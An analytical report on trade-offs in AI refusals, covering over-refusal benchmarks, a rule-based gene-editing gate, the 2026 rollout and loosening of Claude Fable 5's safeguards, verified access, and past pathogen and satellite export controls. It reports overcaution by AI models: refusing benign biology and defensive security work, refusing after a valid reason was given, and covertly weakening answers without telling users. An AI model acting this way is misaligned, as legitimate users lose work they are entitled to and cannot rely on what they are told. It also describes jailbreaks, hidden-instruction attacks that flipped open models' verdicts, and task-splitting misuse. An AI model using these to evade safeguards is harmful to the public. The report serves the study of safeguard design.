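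Among the 19 newer models, those that refused more of the openly harmful prompts still tended to refuse more of the benign ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. But Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Nemotron 3 Super each refused at least 89% of the harmful prompts and under 4% of the benign ones. So a model can be strict about open harm without much over-refusal, and several companies have accepted far more over-refusal than they needed to pass this test.

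At the other extreme, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful prompts. If a refused user can take the request to another model, refusal is only as effective as the most permissive model capable of the task. A civilization that relied on refusal would have to constrain every capable AI system, which begins to look like controlling a physical input such as compute or energy.

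Anthropic's models show how a developer can refuse requests by topic. Of their 2,223 strict refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, a reference to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter between user and model blocks these requests, without the model reasoning about each case. The uniform code is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers assigned it automatically to any answer that a provider's content filter had blocked. All of these models' refusals of the 15 harmful prompts were blocks of this kind, which is better evidence. But a filter could still examine each request closely and return the same message every time.

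This filter did distinguish between requests. When the targets were harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused all borderline requests except those to write scripts about borderline pathogens, of which they refused 35%. The refusals depended on the target and the type of task, and the prompts contained little other information for the filter to use.

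All five authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence and say they have met such refusals in their own work. A company that uses AI models for biology would presumably gain from fewer refusals, and the paper has no statement of competing interests. The authors have published the 141 prompts and their code, so others can check the rates. Their interest is more likely to have affected what they chose to measure than the rates themselves, since the benchmark counts every refusal of benign work and includes no attempt to deceive the models.

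### A gate that ignores the applicant's story

A developer can discard the explanation for a request instead of asking a language model to weigh it. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a rule-based gate for projects that edit the human genome. The gate takes a structured plan stating what the project will insert, where in the genome, by what kind of edit, on what scale, and whether children would inherit the change. It then allows the plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. This is close to the detailed rule that Kaplow describes, which can separate many kinds of case without anyone establishing a purpose.

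The gate refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but those plans are far from independent samples of real research. All 288 come from three templates, and 280 are the same plan for switching off a single gene, with only the gene name changed. If all 288 were independent, the true rate of wrongful refusal would be at most 1.03%, with 95% confidence. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a second upper bound of 63.2%, which treats the three templates as the independent units.

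The fixed templates do not test most of what makes real research hard to classify, including descriptions in a researcher's own words and unusual combinations of edits. Wording can affect even this gate's decisions, since Ali and colleagues found and fixed two cases outside the test set where phrasing had caused a wrongful refusal. The result also covers only refusals, so a plan that the gate held for human review would count as a success even though the researcher would have to wait.

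They measured the other error on a different component, a specialized classifier for protein sequences. It caught 72% of toxins, with a wide uncertainty range of 43% to 89%, and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless proteins. The released gate uses a simpler method, so no single version of the system has both a measured miss rate and a measured false-positive rate.

The gate is harder to manipulate than a language model because it never receives the text accompanying a plan, so instructions hidden there cannot change its verdict. When Ali and colleagues hid such instructions, two open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched from blocking to allowing in three or five of every six attempts, depending on the method. A frontier model resisted all 22 attempts. Their test did not cover the step in which someone turns a request into a structured plan. If a builder enters false details at that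 step, the gate's verdict applies to the false plan rather than the actual project, and an inspector would have to compare the plan with the work to catch the difference.

Ali and colleagues also asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences for hazards. The set contained 482 stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless proteins. Sonnet 5 declined to assess 83% of the stand-ins and 38% of the harmless proteins. Opus 4.8 declined 76% of the stand-ins and 7% of the harmless proteins. Haiku 4.5 declined none and passed every stand-in as safe. If refusals count as detections, J is about 0.45 for Sonnet 5 and 0.70 for Opus 4.8.

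Yet the request was protective because it asked whether a sequence was dangerous. A laboratory making this check would have received the least help with the sequences that mattered most. The models also missed most of the toxins they agreed to assess. Sonnet 5 identified 2 of 83, and Opus 4.8 identified 32 of 114. Their refusals were a much better guide to which sequences were dangerous than their answers were, as would be expected if they refused by topic.

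The specialized classifier did better than both. Counting refusals and warnings together, Opus 4.8 caught 83% of the toxins at a false-positive rate of 8%, while the classifier caught 98.8% at the same rate. All three language models come from one developer and answered each query once, so the comparison is weak evidence about other companies' models. Still, it suggests that narrow, purpose-built tools could provide much of the separation between forbidden and legitimate work that a restraint needs, at least where the hazard lies in the object itself rather than in the user's intent.

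### When the user gives a good reason

A telescope team refused by an AI system would naturally explain itself, but the evidence on whether that helps is discouraging. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive. Models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, including answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack.

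Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorization, for instance by saying that the user belonged to the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. This may be because students mentioned authorization mainly in their more alarming requests. Rewording refused prompts to leave out the claim cut the refusal rate to 13.7%, though repeating them unchanged might also have reversed some refusals.

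Those models are obsolete, but RefusalBench found something similar. In a smaller follow-up test, Weidener and colleagues told the models in advance that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Sonnet 4.6 then refused 62% of benign prompts, up from 42%, and Opus 4.7 refused all of them, up from 92%.

A claim that anyone can type is poor evidence, so this is less perverse than it looks. If probe builders claim to be astronomers as often as astronomers do, the claim should change nothing, and if they make it more often, it should raise suspicion. The problem is that the claim can't be checked. Verified access could make it better evidence, because an applicant would then have to do more than type a sentence to make a false claim.

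Pattison and colleagues tested cases in which the user's reason is moral. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules were fair, and the others had an obvious defect: the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Examples include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule the employer changed retroactively.

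Across 18 configurations, the models declined 75.4% of requests about defective rules, either outright or by offering sympathy and alternatives without helping with the request itself. They declined about 96% of requests about fair rules. J for these rates is only about 0.20. Some requests required dangerous knowledge regardless of the rule's merits, but the models still declined 59.6% of requests that did not.

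Models discussed the reason for an exception in 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, and in more than half of their refusals in those cases. The AI grader counted discussion more generously than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, models often recognized the reason for an exception and still refused. Grok 4, the most helpful model, assisted with 58% of the requests about defective rules but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones, so its helpfulness came largely from being permissive.

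Pattison and colleagues regard these refusals as failures of moral reasoning. But skilled people trying to get around a restraint will prepare good reasons for breaking the rule, and a model cannot verify them. A model that discusses an exception and then refuses is at least hard to manipulate. It is also applying a fixed rule where its designers may have wanted a standard that allows for judgment, so it refuses people with genuine exceptions.

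### Projects with many steps

A starship or a telescope takes thousands of requests, so small error rates compound. Suppose a project needs ten answers and a single refusal ends it. If a model wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate requests, as Grok 4.20 did in RefusalBench, 74% of legitimate projects will finish. At Claude Opus 4.6's refusal rate of 33%, fewer than 2% of them will. These figures assume that refusals are independent, but real refusals cluster by type of task, so some projects would meet none and others would stop at once.

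The extra steps also give the model more information. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools, in a simulated environment with 1,000 families of tasks. Each family includes a task that looks risky but is within the user's authority, and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action. Both use the same tools and workflow, and the facts that separate them may appear only after the agent has begun. These tasks are closer to the probe and telescope cases than any single prompt is.

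Most of the leading systems blocked nearly all the forbidden actions but failed at much of the authorized work. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions and completed 28.7% of the authorized work. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. Kimi K3 did best among the strict systems, blocking 99.5% and completing 58.7%.

An agent can fail at an authorized task because it isn't capable enough, so the false positive rates implied by these completion rates are too high. The ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. The difference suggests that caution, rather than lack of capability, caused most of the ordinary version's failures. The uncensored version also blocked fewer forbidden actions, 66.4% compared with 97.4%.

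Yang, Mi and colleagues also reduced both errors together, despite the usual trade-off between them. They trained a small add-on that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has learned so far. Across ten configurations, it raised completion of authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of forbidden actions by 5.4. They tested it on their own benchmark, and blocking got worse in two of the ten configurations. In the two-curve model, the average gains on both measures mean greater separation, not just a different threshold. But that separation depends on evidence from a simulated environment with accurate records, whereas a probe builder would control many of the records an agent consulted and could falsify them.

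High block rates may not carry over to other kinds of work either. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafePro, a set of 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations, on which most models behaved unsafely about half the time or more. When asked, the models could often recognize what was unsafe, but they did not apply that knowledge while working as agents. In the refusals that Pattison and colleagues studied, models also reasoned about a consideration without acting on it, but the result was too much caution.

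### What staged requests cannot measure

Test designers include many forbidden or hazardous cases to have enough to measure. In the protein-screening test, 57% of the sequences were toxins, which helps explain why about 94% of the sequences that Opus 4.8 declined to assess were toxins. That percentage would be much lower at a realistic base rate, which staged requests cannot measure.

These tests also don't show how models respond to people with real harmful intent. In most of them, the designer assigns each request a purpose and writes it to match. The exception is the security competition, where real people typed the prompts under pressure, but none of them meant any harm. No study observed people who wanted something forbidden, had time to learn how the model responded, and adapted.

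The most serious omission is a forbidden project split into parts that each look harmless, which a judge can catch only by seeing the parts together. Ali and colleagues added a monitor to their gate that reassembles a series of requests from its log, and it caught all 120 split plans they tried. They built it to detect the two kinds of splitting those plans used, and they present the result as a check that the mechanism works, leaving open whether it would catch new methods of disguise. The monitor also needs the whole series in one log, and builders who divided the work among rival companies' models would leave each company with only part of it.

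## Deployed systems: safeguards widened and narrowed in 2026

A company that runs an AI model for the public encounters ordinary users in their real proportions and attackers who come back after a refusal, both of which staged tests leave out. The fullest public record of this concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with unusually broad safeguards that it later loosened in steps. Most of the record comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

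### A narrow screen at the start of the year

Anthropic's earlier safeguards in biology were much narrower. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports a test of a new screen on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the previous December. The screen covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ran as a *shadow deployment*, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its first system of this kind.

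Some of those flags may be correct, so the false-positive rate may be slightly lower than 0.05%, but it can't be much lower unless attackers are common. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with such a weapon, at most 2% of the flags are correct.

Paid testers then made 198,000 attempts to break the system over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the previous system had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by almost three quarters, while the share of ordinary queries refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050% in the paper's own comparison. Both kinds of error seem to have declined, but the evidence on robustness is thin, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of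 one or none.

Seventeen hundred hours is less than a year's work for one person. That might deter a lone criminal, but a group that expects to spend decades on a starship could easily put in the time. The attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers used two known attack methods to disguise questions from a graduate-level science exam, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other.

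### The June launch

By June, Anthropic was no longer sure that such a narrow screen was enough. Its newest models could do more scientific work, and it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research. In one test on the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, its strongest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

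On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, and released Claude Fable 5, which had all the safeguards, to everyone else. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. With this *fallback*, a false positive harms the user less than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer from the older model.

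Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August it also said that it had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Both can be true because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. Although the safeguards rarely fired overall, their false-positive rate in biology was near 100%, which made the AI judge about as indiscriminate in that field as a launch ban.

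(The 5% is less of a jump from December's 0.05% than it looks. A session can contain many queries. If each of 20 queries had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 1% of sessions would contain one.)

One safeguard weakened Fable's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page technical document and expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers protested within hours, and that the company apologized and agreed to make the limits visible. A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one in at least one way, because a scientist who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor can't appeal or switch to another tool, and may rely on the answer.

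### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the model's cybersecurity safeguards are so broad. Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. The classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a safety margin of probably harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

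A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent, and Anthropic says it also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. If the safeguards block requests well beyond the dangerous ones, a weak jailbreak is likely to unlock something in the margin and leave the dangerous requests blocked. Anthropic thinks every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June was of this minor kind, though it also decided which requests counted as harmful.

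Anthropic estimated that refining the biology classifier before launch would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone. It chose instead to release Fable early to programmers, analysts and most other users, and to give biologists the weaker model.

### Nineteen days without the model

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

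The order became a total stop because Anthropic had no identity checks and could not tell which users it covered. Nationality was also a poor proxy for the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and an American attacker could have used that method as easily as a foreign one. As written, the order covered harmless foreign users but not American attackers, and in practice it also cut off every harmless American user.

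Some users regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone regained access to Fable, even though Mythos has weaker safeguards. On June 26, the government approved restoring Mythos to a set of US organizations. Anthropic already knew who its Mythos users were, which presumably made the exception possible.

Anthropic says the bypass was minor. It found that several less capable models could do what Fable had done in the Amazon report, and it says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Accounts of the government's reasoning are mostly second-hand. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* mentions reports that new guardrails had eased official concerns. If Anthropic is right, every user lost the model for nineteen days because of a nearly harmless failure. But a government has reason to assume the worst when it knows that a safeguard has failed and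 doesn't know how much the failure would help an attacker.

Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to supply that missing estimate. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. In the expected-loss formula, this would mean estimating H separately for each kind of miss.

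Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh the increase against the gain. The 99% figure applies to one technique that the developers had already studied, so it is poor evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet.

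### Two rounds of narrowing

On August 7, Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier with a retrained version. Staff had first rewritten the underlying list of permitted and prohibited content to describe harmless uses in detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's testing. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so virologists may have seen no improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

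Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first claims 60% fewer false positives, then says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. An intervention can be correct, so the two claims are equivalent only if nearly every intervention was a mistake. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated the claim about false positives.

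Part of the September reduction came from a change in what Anthropic allows. In June the company treated searching for software vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search for them, but writing code that exploits a vulnerability still triggers a fallback, as does penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. If, for example, 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had stopped vulnerability searches, permitting those searches would account for 40 of the 60 interventions that disappeared, and better discrimination for only 20. Anthropic has not published the actual split.

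The August update is better evidence that the safeguards improved at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because Anthropic kept its block on dual-use research and tried to exempt everyday questions. But by its own description, Anthropic also moved the boundary of what it blocks closer to the harmful end, which gives up part of the safety margin. Separating the two effects would require the miss rates from before and after each update, and Anthropic published neither.

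| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable's safeguards | Reported effect on legitimate use | Reported evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a wide safety margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of paid testing |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding flagged, no figure | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
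| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research |
| September 1 | Narrower cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer interventions per session | No critical-severity jailbreak found |

A *universal jailbreak* is a technique that gets an AI system to give a whole class of harmful answers. Failing to find one shows that the safeguards are hard to bypass for a whole class of requests at once, but it gives little indication of how many individual harmful requests get through.

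### What the blocks cost researchers

Organizations that test AI models were among the first to encounter Fable's safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their experiences from the days before the suspension. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. Fable refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, which supports Anthropic's description of the launch.

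Vals AI also measured how much the fallback helped. On a graduate-level science exam, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. So Fable refused more than a third of the exam, and the older model answered nearly all of those questions correctly. A fallback reduces performance little when the weaker model can handle the task. On the much harder tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable worked alone and 17.6% where the safeguards passed work to Opus 4.8, though the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

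Anthropic had begun keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its verified evaluation because it would not hand over its secret test questions. Account review therefore has drawbacks even for users whose requests are never blocked.

Biologists still met refusals after the August update, including from other Claude models. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, bursts human cells in a patient's sample so that the remaining DNA comes mostly from microbes. Removing human DNA this way is a step in metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample. Claude Opus 5 and all four open-weight models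 answered, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick, who wrote the question, gave the best two answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. DeepSeek's 85% answer cost five cents.

The comparison shows that a scientist who was refused could get a good answer elsewhere within minutes. An attacker who asked the same question could too, so the refusal inconvenienced the honest user without protecting anyone. It also shows that safeguards widened again soon after Anthropic had narrowed Fable's. According to the notice that Opus 5.5 displayed to Constantinides, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable than its predecessors. The comparison used only one question and one grader, so it cannot establish a refusal rate or which model answers best.

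An anonymous biologist had attacked the whole policy in June, while Fable was offline, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The biologist argues that all technologies are dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict one must show that its harms are unusually large relative to its benefits. According to the biologist, Anthropic has offered frightening scenarios without that evidence, and slow experiments limit biology far more than a shortage of reasoning does. The biologist also warns that if every future model had Fable's launch safeguards, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

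Anthropic's August post does not mention the essay, but it addresses several of these points. The update restored answers to most of the health and coursework questions. Anthropic cites its own assessments as evidence of danger, which found that Fable could give a weapon maker significant help unavailable elsewhere. It agrees that beneficial and harmful biology overlap. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom, and making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen. Unlike the essay, Anthropic concludes that broad blocks are necessary because skilled attackers can pass off dangerous work as ordinary research.

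The biologist's point about slow experiments weakens both the case for restriction and the complaint against it. If reasoning is not the bottleneck, a model adds little to a weapons program, and biologists lose little when it refuses them. However, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein designers. The more accurate that claim is, the more Anthropic's blocks hold back every laboratory that has to use a weaker model.

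### When the purpose stays unknown

In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved *gain-of-function* research, which makes a virus more dangerous to study it and can lead to vaccines. In May, a scientist had asked Claude for help with a grant application for such experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to WDBO.

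Anthropic banned the accounts without establishing what the researchers wanted. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names, countries and pathogens partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. It knew that they had evaded controls on users from blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their work. A company can check for such violations, so Anthropic could act without deciding whether the grant was for a vaccine or a weapon. But a researcher developing a vaccine in a blocked region also has a reason to hide, so Anthropic may have stopped legitimate work.

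The company drew a similar lesson about the limits of reading requests. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company concluded safeguards in this area will need information about accounts and institutions to verify that users are legitimate. The company also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

The same disclosure includes examples of users splitting a forbidden project into pieces, a tactic that staged tests have barely measured. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed the software's purpose and divided the work among sessions so that no single session showed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a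 rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

Anthropic eventually connected the accounts and banned them, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude. Account review can catch a project split across accounts, but may do so only after the builders have got much of the help they need.

### Verified access

If a company cannot tell what a request is for, it can check the person who sent it. Anthropic runs two verified-access programs. The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams looser cybersecurity safeguards for defensive work. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives life scientists looser biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. OpenAI has planned fuller biology access for vetted institutions.

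Access was very narrow at first. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organizations, and the life sciences program had just enrolled its first participants. This excluded scientists in other countries, including many in the tropics, where chikungunya does most of its harm. Around the same time, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories after verifying the head of each one, but members working in biology and chemistry still had to use the weaker Opus models for their research.

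By November Anthropic had expanded both programs. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, while the public version keeps its strong safeguards in both fields. Applicants must still belong to an organization that Anthropic is willing to vet, which probably excludes independent researchers and many students. By default, Anthropic also retains Mythos users' data for 30 days.

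Because Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, comparing their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a coding test in September, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, a difference too small to mean much. For protein design, it lists 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, so being allowed to do the work seems to matter more to a protein designer than having the strongest model. It lists no protein design score for Fable, and the safeguards' effect in that field, where it should be largest, remains unpublished.

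Verification can establish that an applicant belongs to a real institution, but not what the institution intends. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs, and such programs can employ scientists with excellent credentials. Similarly, a probe builder might hold a genuine post at an observatory. Restricting access to trusted countries reduces that risk but turns away honest scientists elsewhere.

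### How far the companies' own figures go

Outsiders can check a company's claims about refusals fairly easily, because they only have to send requests and count the answers. Vals AI did this at Fable's launch, and anyone could repeat it after each update with the public prompts from RefusalBench. Averages across live traffic are harder to interpret because they depend on who still uses the model. If biologists stop using a model that keeps refusing them, the share of sessions with a fallback drops even though the classifier has not changed.

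Misses are much harder to check from outside, because a tester needs dangerous expertise to recognize a harmful answer and usually needs the company's permission to look for one. Anthropic reports that only one of the misuse cases it disclosed in September, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is weak evidence that the safeguards on those models work, because the disclosure covers nine months and Fable was available to the public for only about nine weeks of them. Attackers could meanwhile use Opus models, which had looser safeguards, and the company could count only the misuse it detected.

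Anthropic has commercial reasons to report few false positives and political reasons to report strong safeguards, but it has also published unwelcome facts. At launch it disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable in brief testing. It has since promised to let US government officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. Those tests could produce an independent miss rate, although the promise does not include publishing the results.

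## Past physical controls: measured effects on science, satellites and medicine

Governments restricted dangerous goods long before companies screened requests to AI models. Researchers have measured the side effects of a few of these controls, including American rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens, export rules for satellites, and limits on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. None of the three was a total ban. Scientists could still study anthrax after a background check, companies could apply for an export license, and people with colds could still buy a small packet of decongestant. A complete ban on heavy launches would probably harm legitimate users more than any of these controls did.

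### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law stopped him from owning them. The supplier wanted evidence that he ran a laboratory, so Harris faxed a false letterhead with his home address. Staff became suspicious only when he telephoned to complain about slow delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment.

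*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how the law tightened after that. From 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of 42 listed agents had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Laboratories that held an agent but never moved it did not have to register. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. When the FBI asked which laboratories had that strain, the CDC could give it only a partial list.

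The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a dangerous agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred some groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents at all. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required every holder of a listed agent to register, secure its laboratory and submit its staff to government background checks. By the end of 2012 the program had approved more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people. It works much like verified access to an AI model, except that approved people get access to a physical agent.

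Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined whether these laws had damaged research. They compared papers from before and after 2002 on two controlled agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. As a check, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a controlled agent. If the laws did the damage, research on anthrax and Ebola should have suffered more than research on *Klebsiella*.

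By most measures, the controlled fields grew. Scientists published more papers on both agents, and new authors and more institutions joined the research. But they published fewer papers per research dollar, according to the study figures Morse cites.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (controlled) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
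| Ebola virus (controlled) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Klebsiella (not controlled) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues estimate that the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because Klebsiella papers also became about 50% more expensive. Dividing by that general rise leaves an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. If the cost of anthrax papers had risen only as fast as that of Klebsiella papers, a million dollars would have bought about 11 anthrax papers instead of 3.

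The laws probably caused only part of that gap. The anthrax letters brought new rules and much more money at the same time, and Klebsiella got neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the money. When a field's funding jumps, much of the money goes into buildings, equipment and people who have not published yet. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research funded. Experiments on primates in a high-containment laboratory cost far more than work in a dish, and universities were charging more of their salaries to grants. Morse had a stake in the question because he worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that framed the original rules, but these objections would hold regardless of who made them.

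Collaboration changed less than critics had feared. Joint work with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Researchers interviewed by Dias and colleagues said their partnerships had survived, though exchanging organisms had become slow and nearly everyone complained about paperwork. In an earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Some curators reportedly destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them. Nobody knows how many did, or how many of those collections would have been lost anyway for lack of funds. Even so, 93% of investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these agents.

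Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, but reported no thefts. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the missing package. The rules seem to have kept the listed agents inside approved laboratories, although nobody knows how many people tried to steal one.

A determined group can get around the rules by recruiting or becoming an approved insider, or by collecting an agent outdoors. The spores in the 2001 anthrax letters presumably came from a federal laboratory. Securing laboratories gives close to complete protection against smallpox, which no longer circulates, but anthrax occurs naturally in the United States and many other countries, and a person with some microbiological training can isolate it. For years the government applied the same controls to every agent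 on the list, so scientists faced the same burden whether or not the controls achieved much. In 2010 the president ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous agents for stricter treatment, and a federal panel chose 13.

### Satellites on the munitions list

Rockets that launch communications satellites have much in common with long-range missiles. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite aboard, and American companies helped investigate the failure. A congressional committee later concluded that such help could make Chinese missiles more reliable. From 1999 the United States treated commercial satellites as munitions, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR.

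These rules cover components as well as whole satellites. A French satellite containing a controlled American part needed American permission to launch, which the United States would not give for a Chinese rocket. Most Western satellites contained American parts, so the rules let the United States control which rockets could carry those satellites.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) is the fullest record of losses from export controls. The bureau, which handles exports of dual-use goods for the Commerce Department, could legally compel answers, and 3,780 companies, universities and other organizations completed the survey. That makes it better than a voluntary survey, which would have attracted mainly people with a complaint. But respondents estimated their own losses and had an obvious reason to want looser rules. In a sense the bureau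 did too, because the reform then under discussion would move satellites from the State Department's control list to Commerce's.

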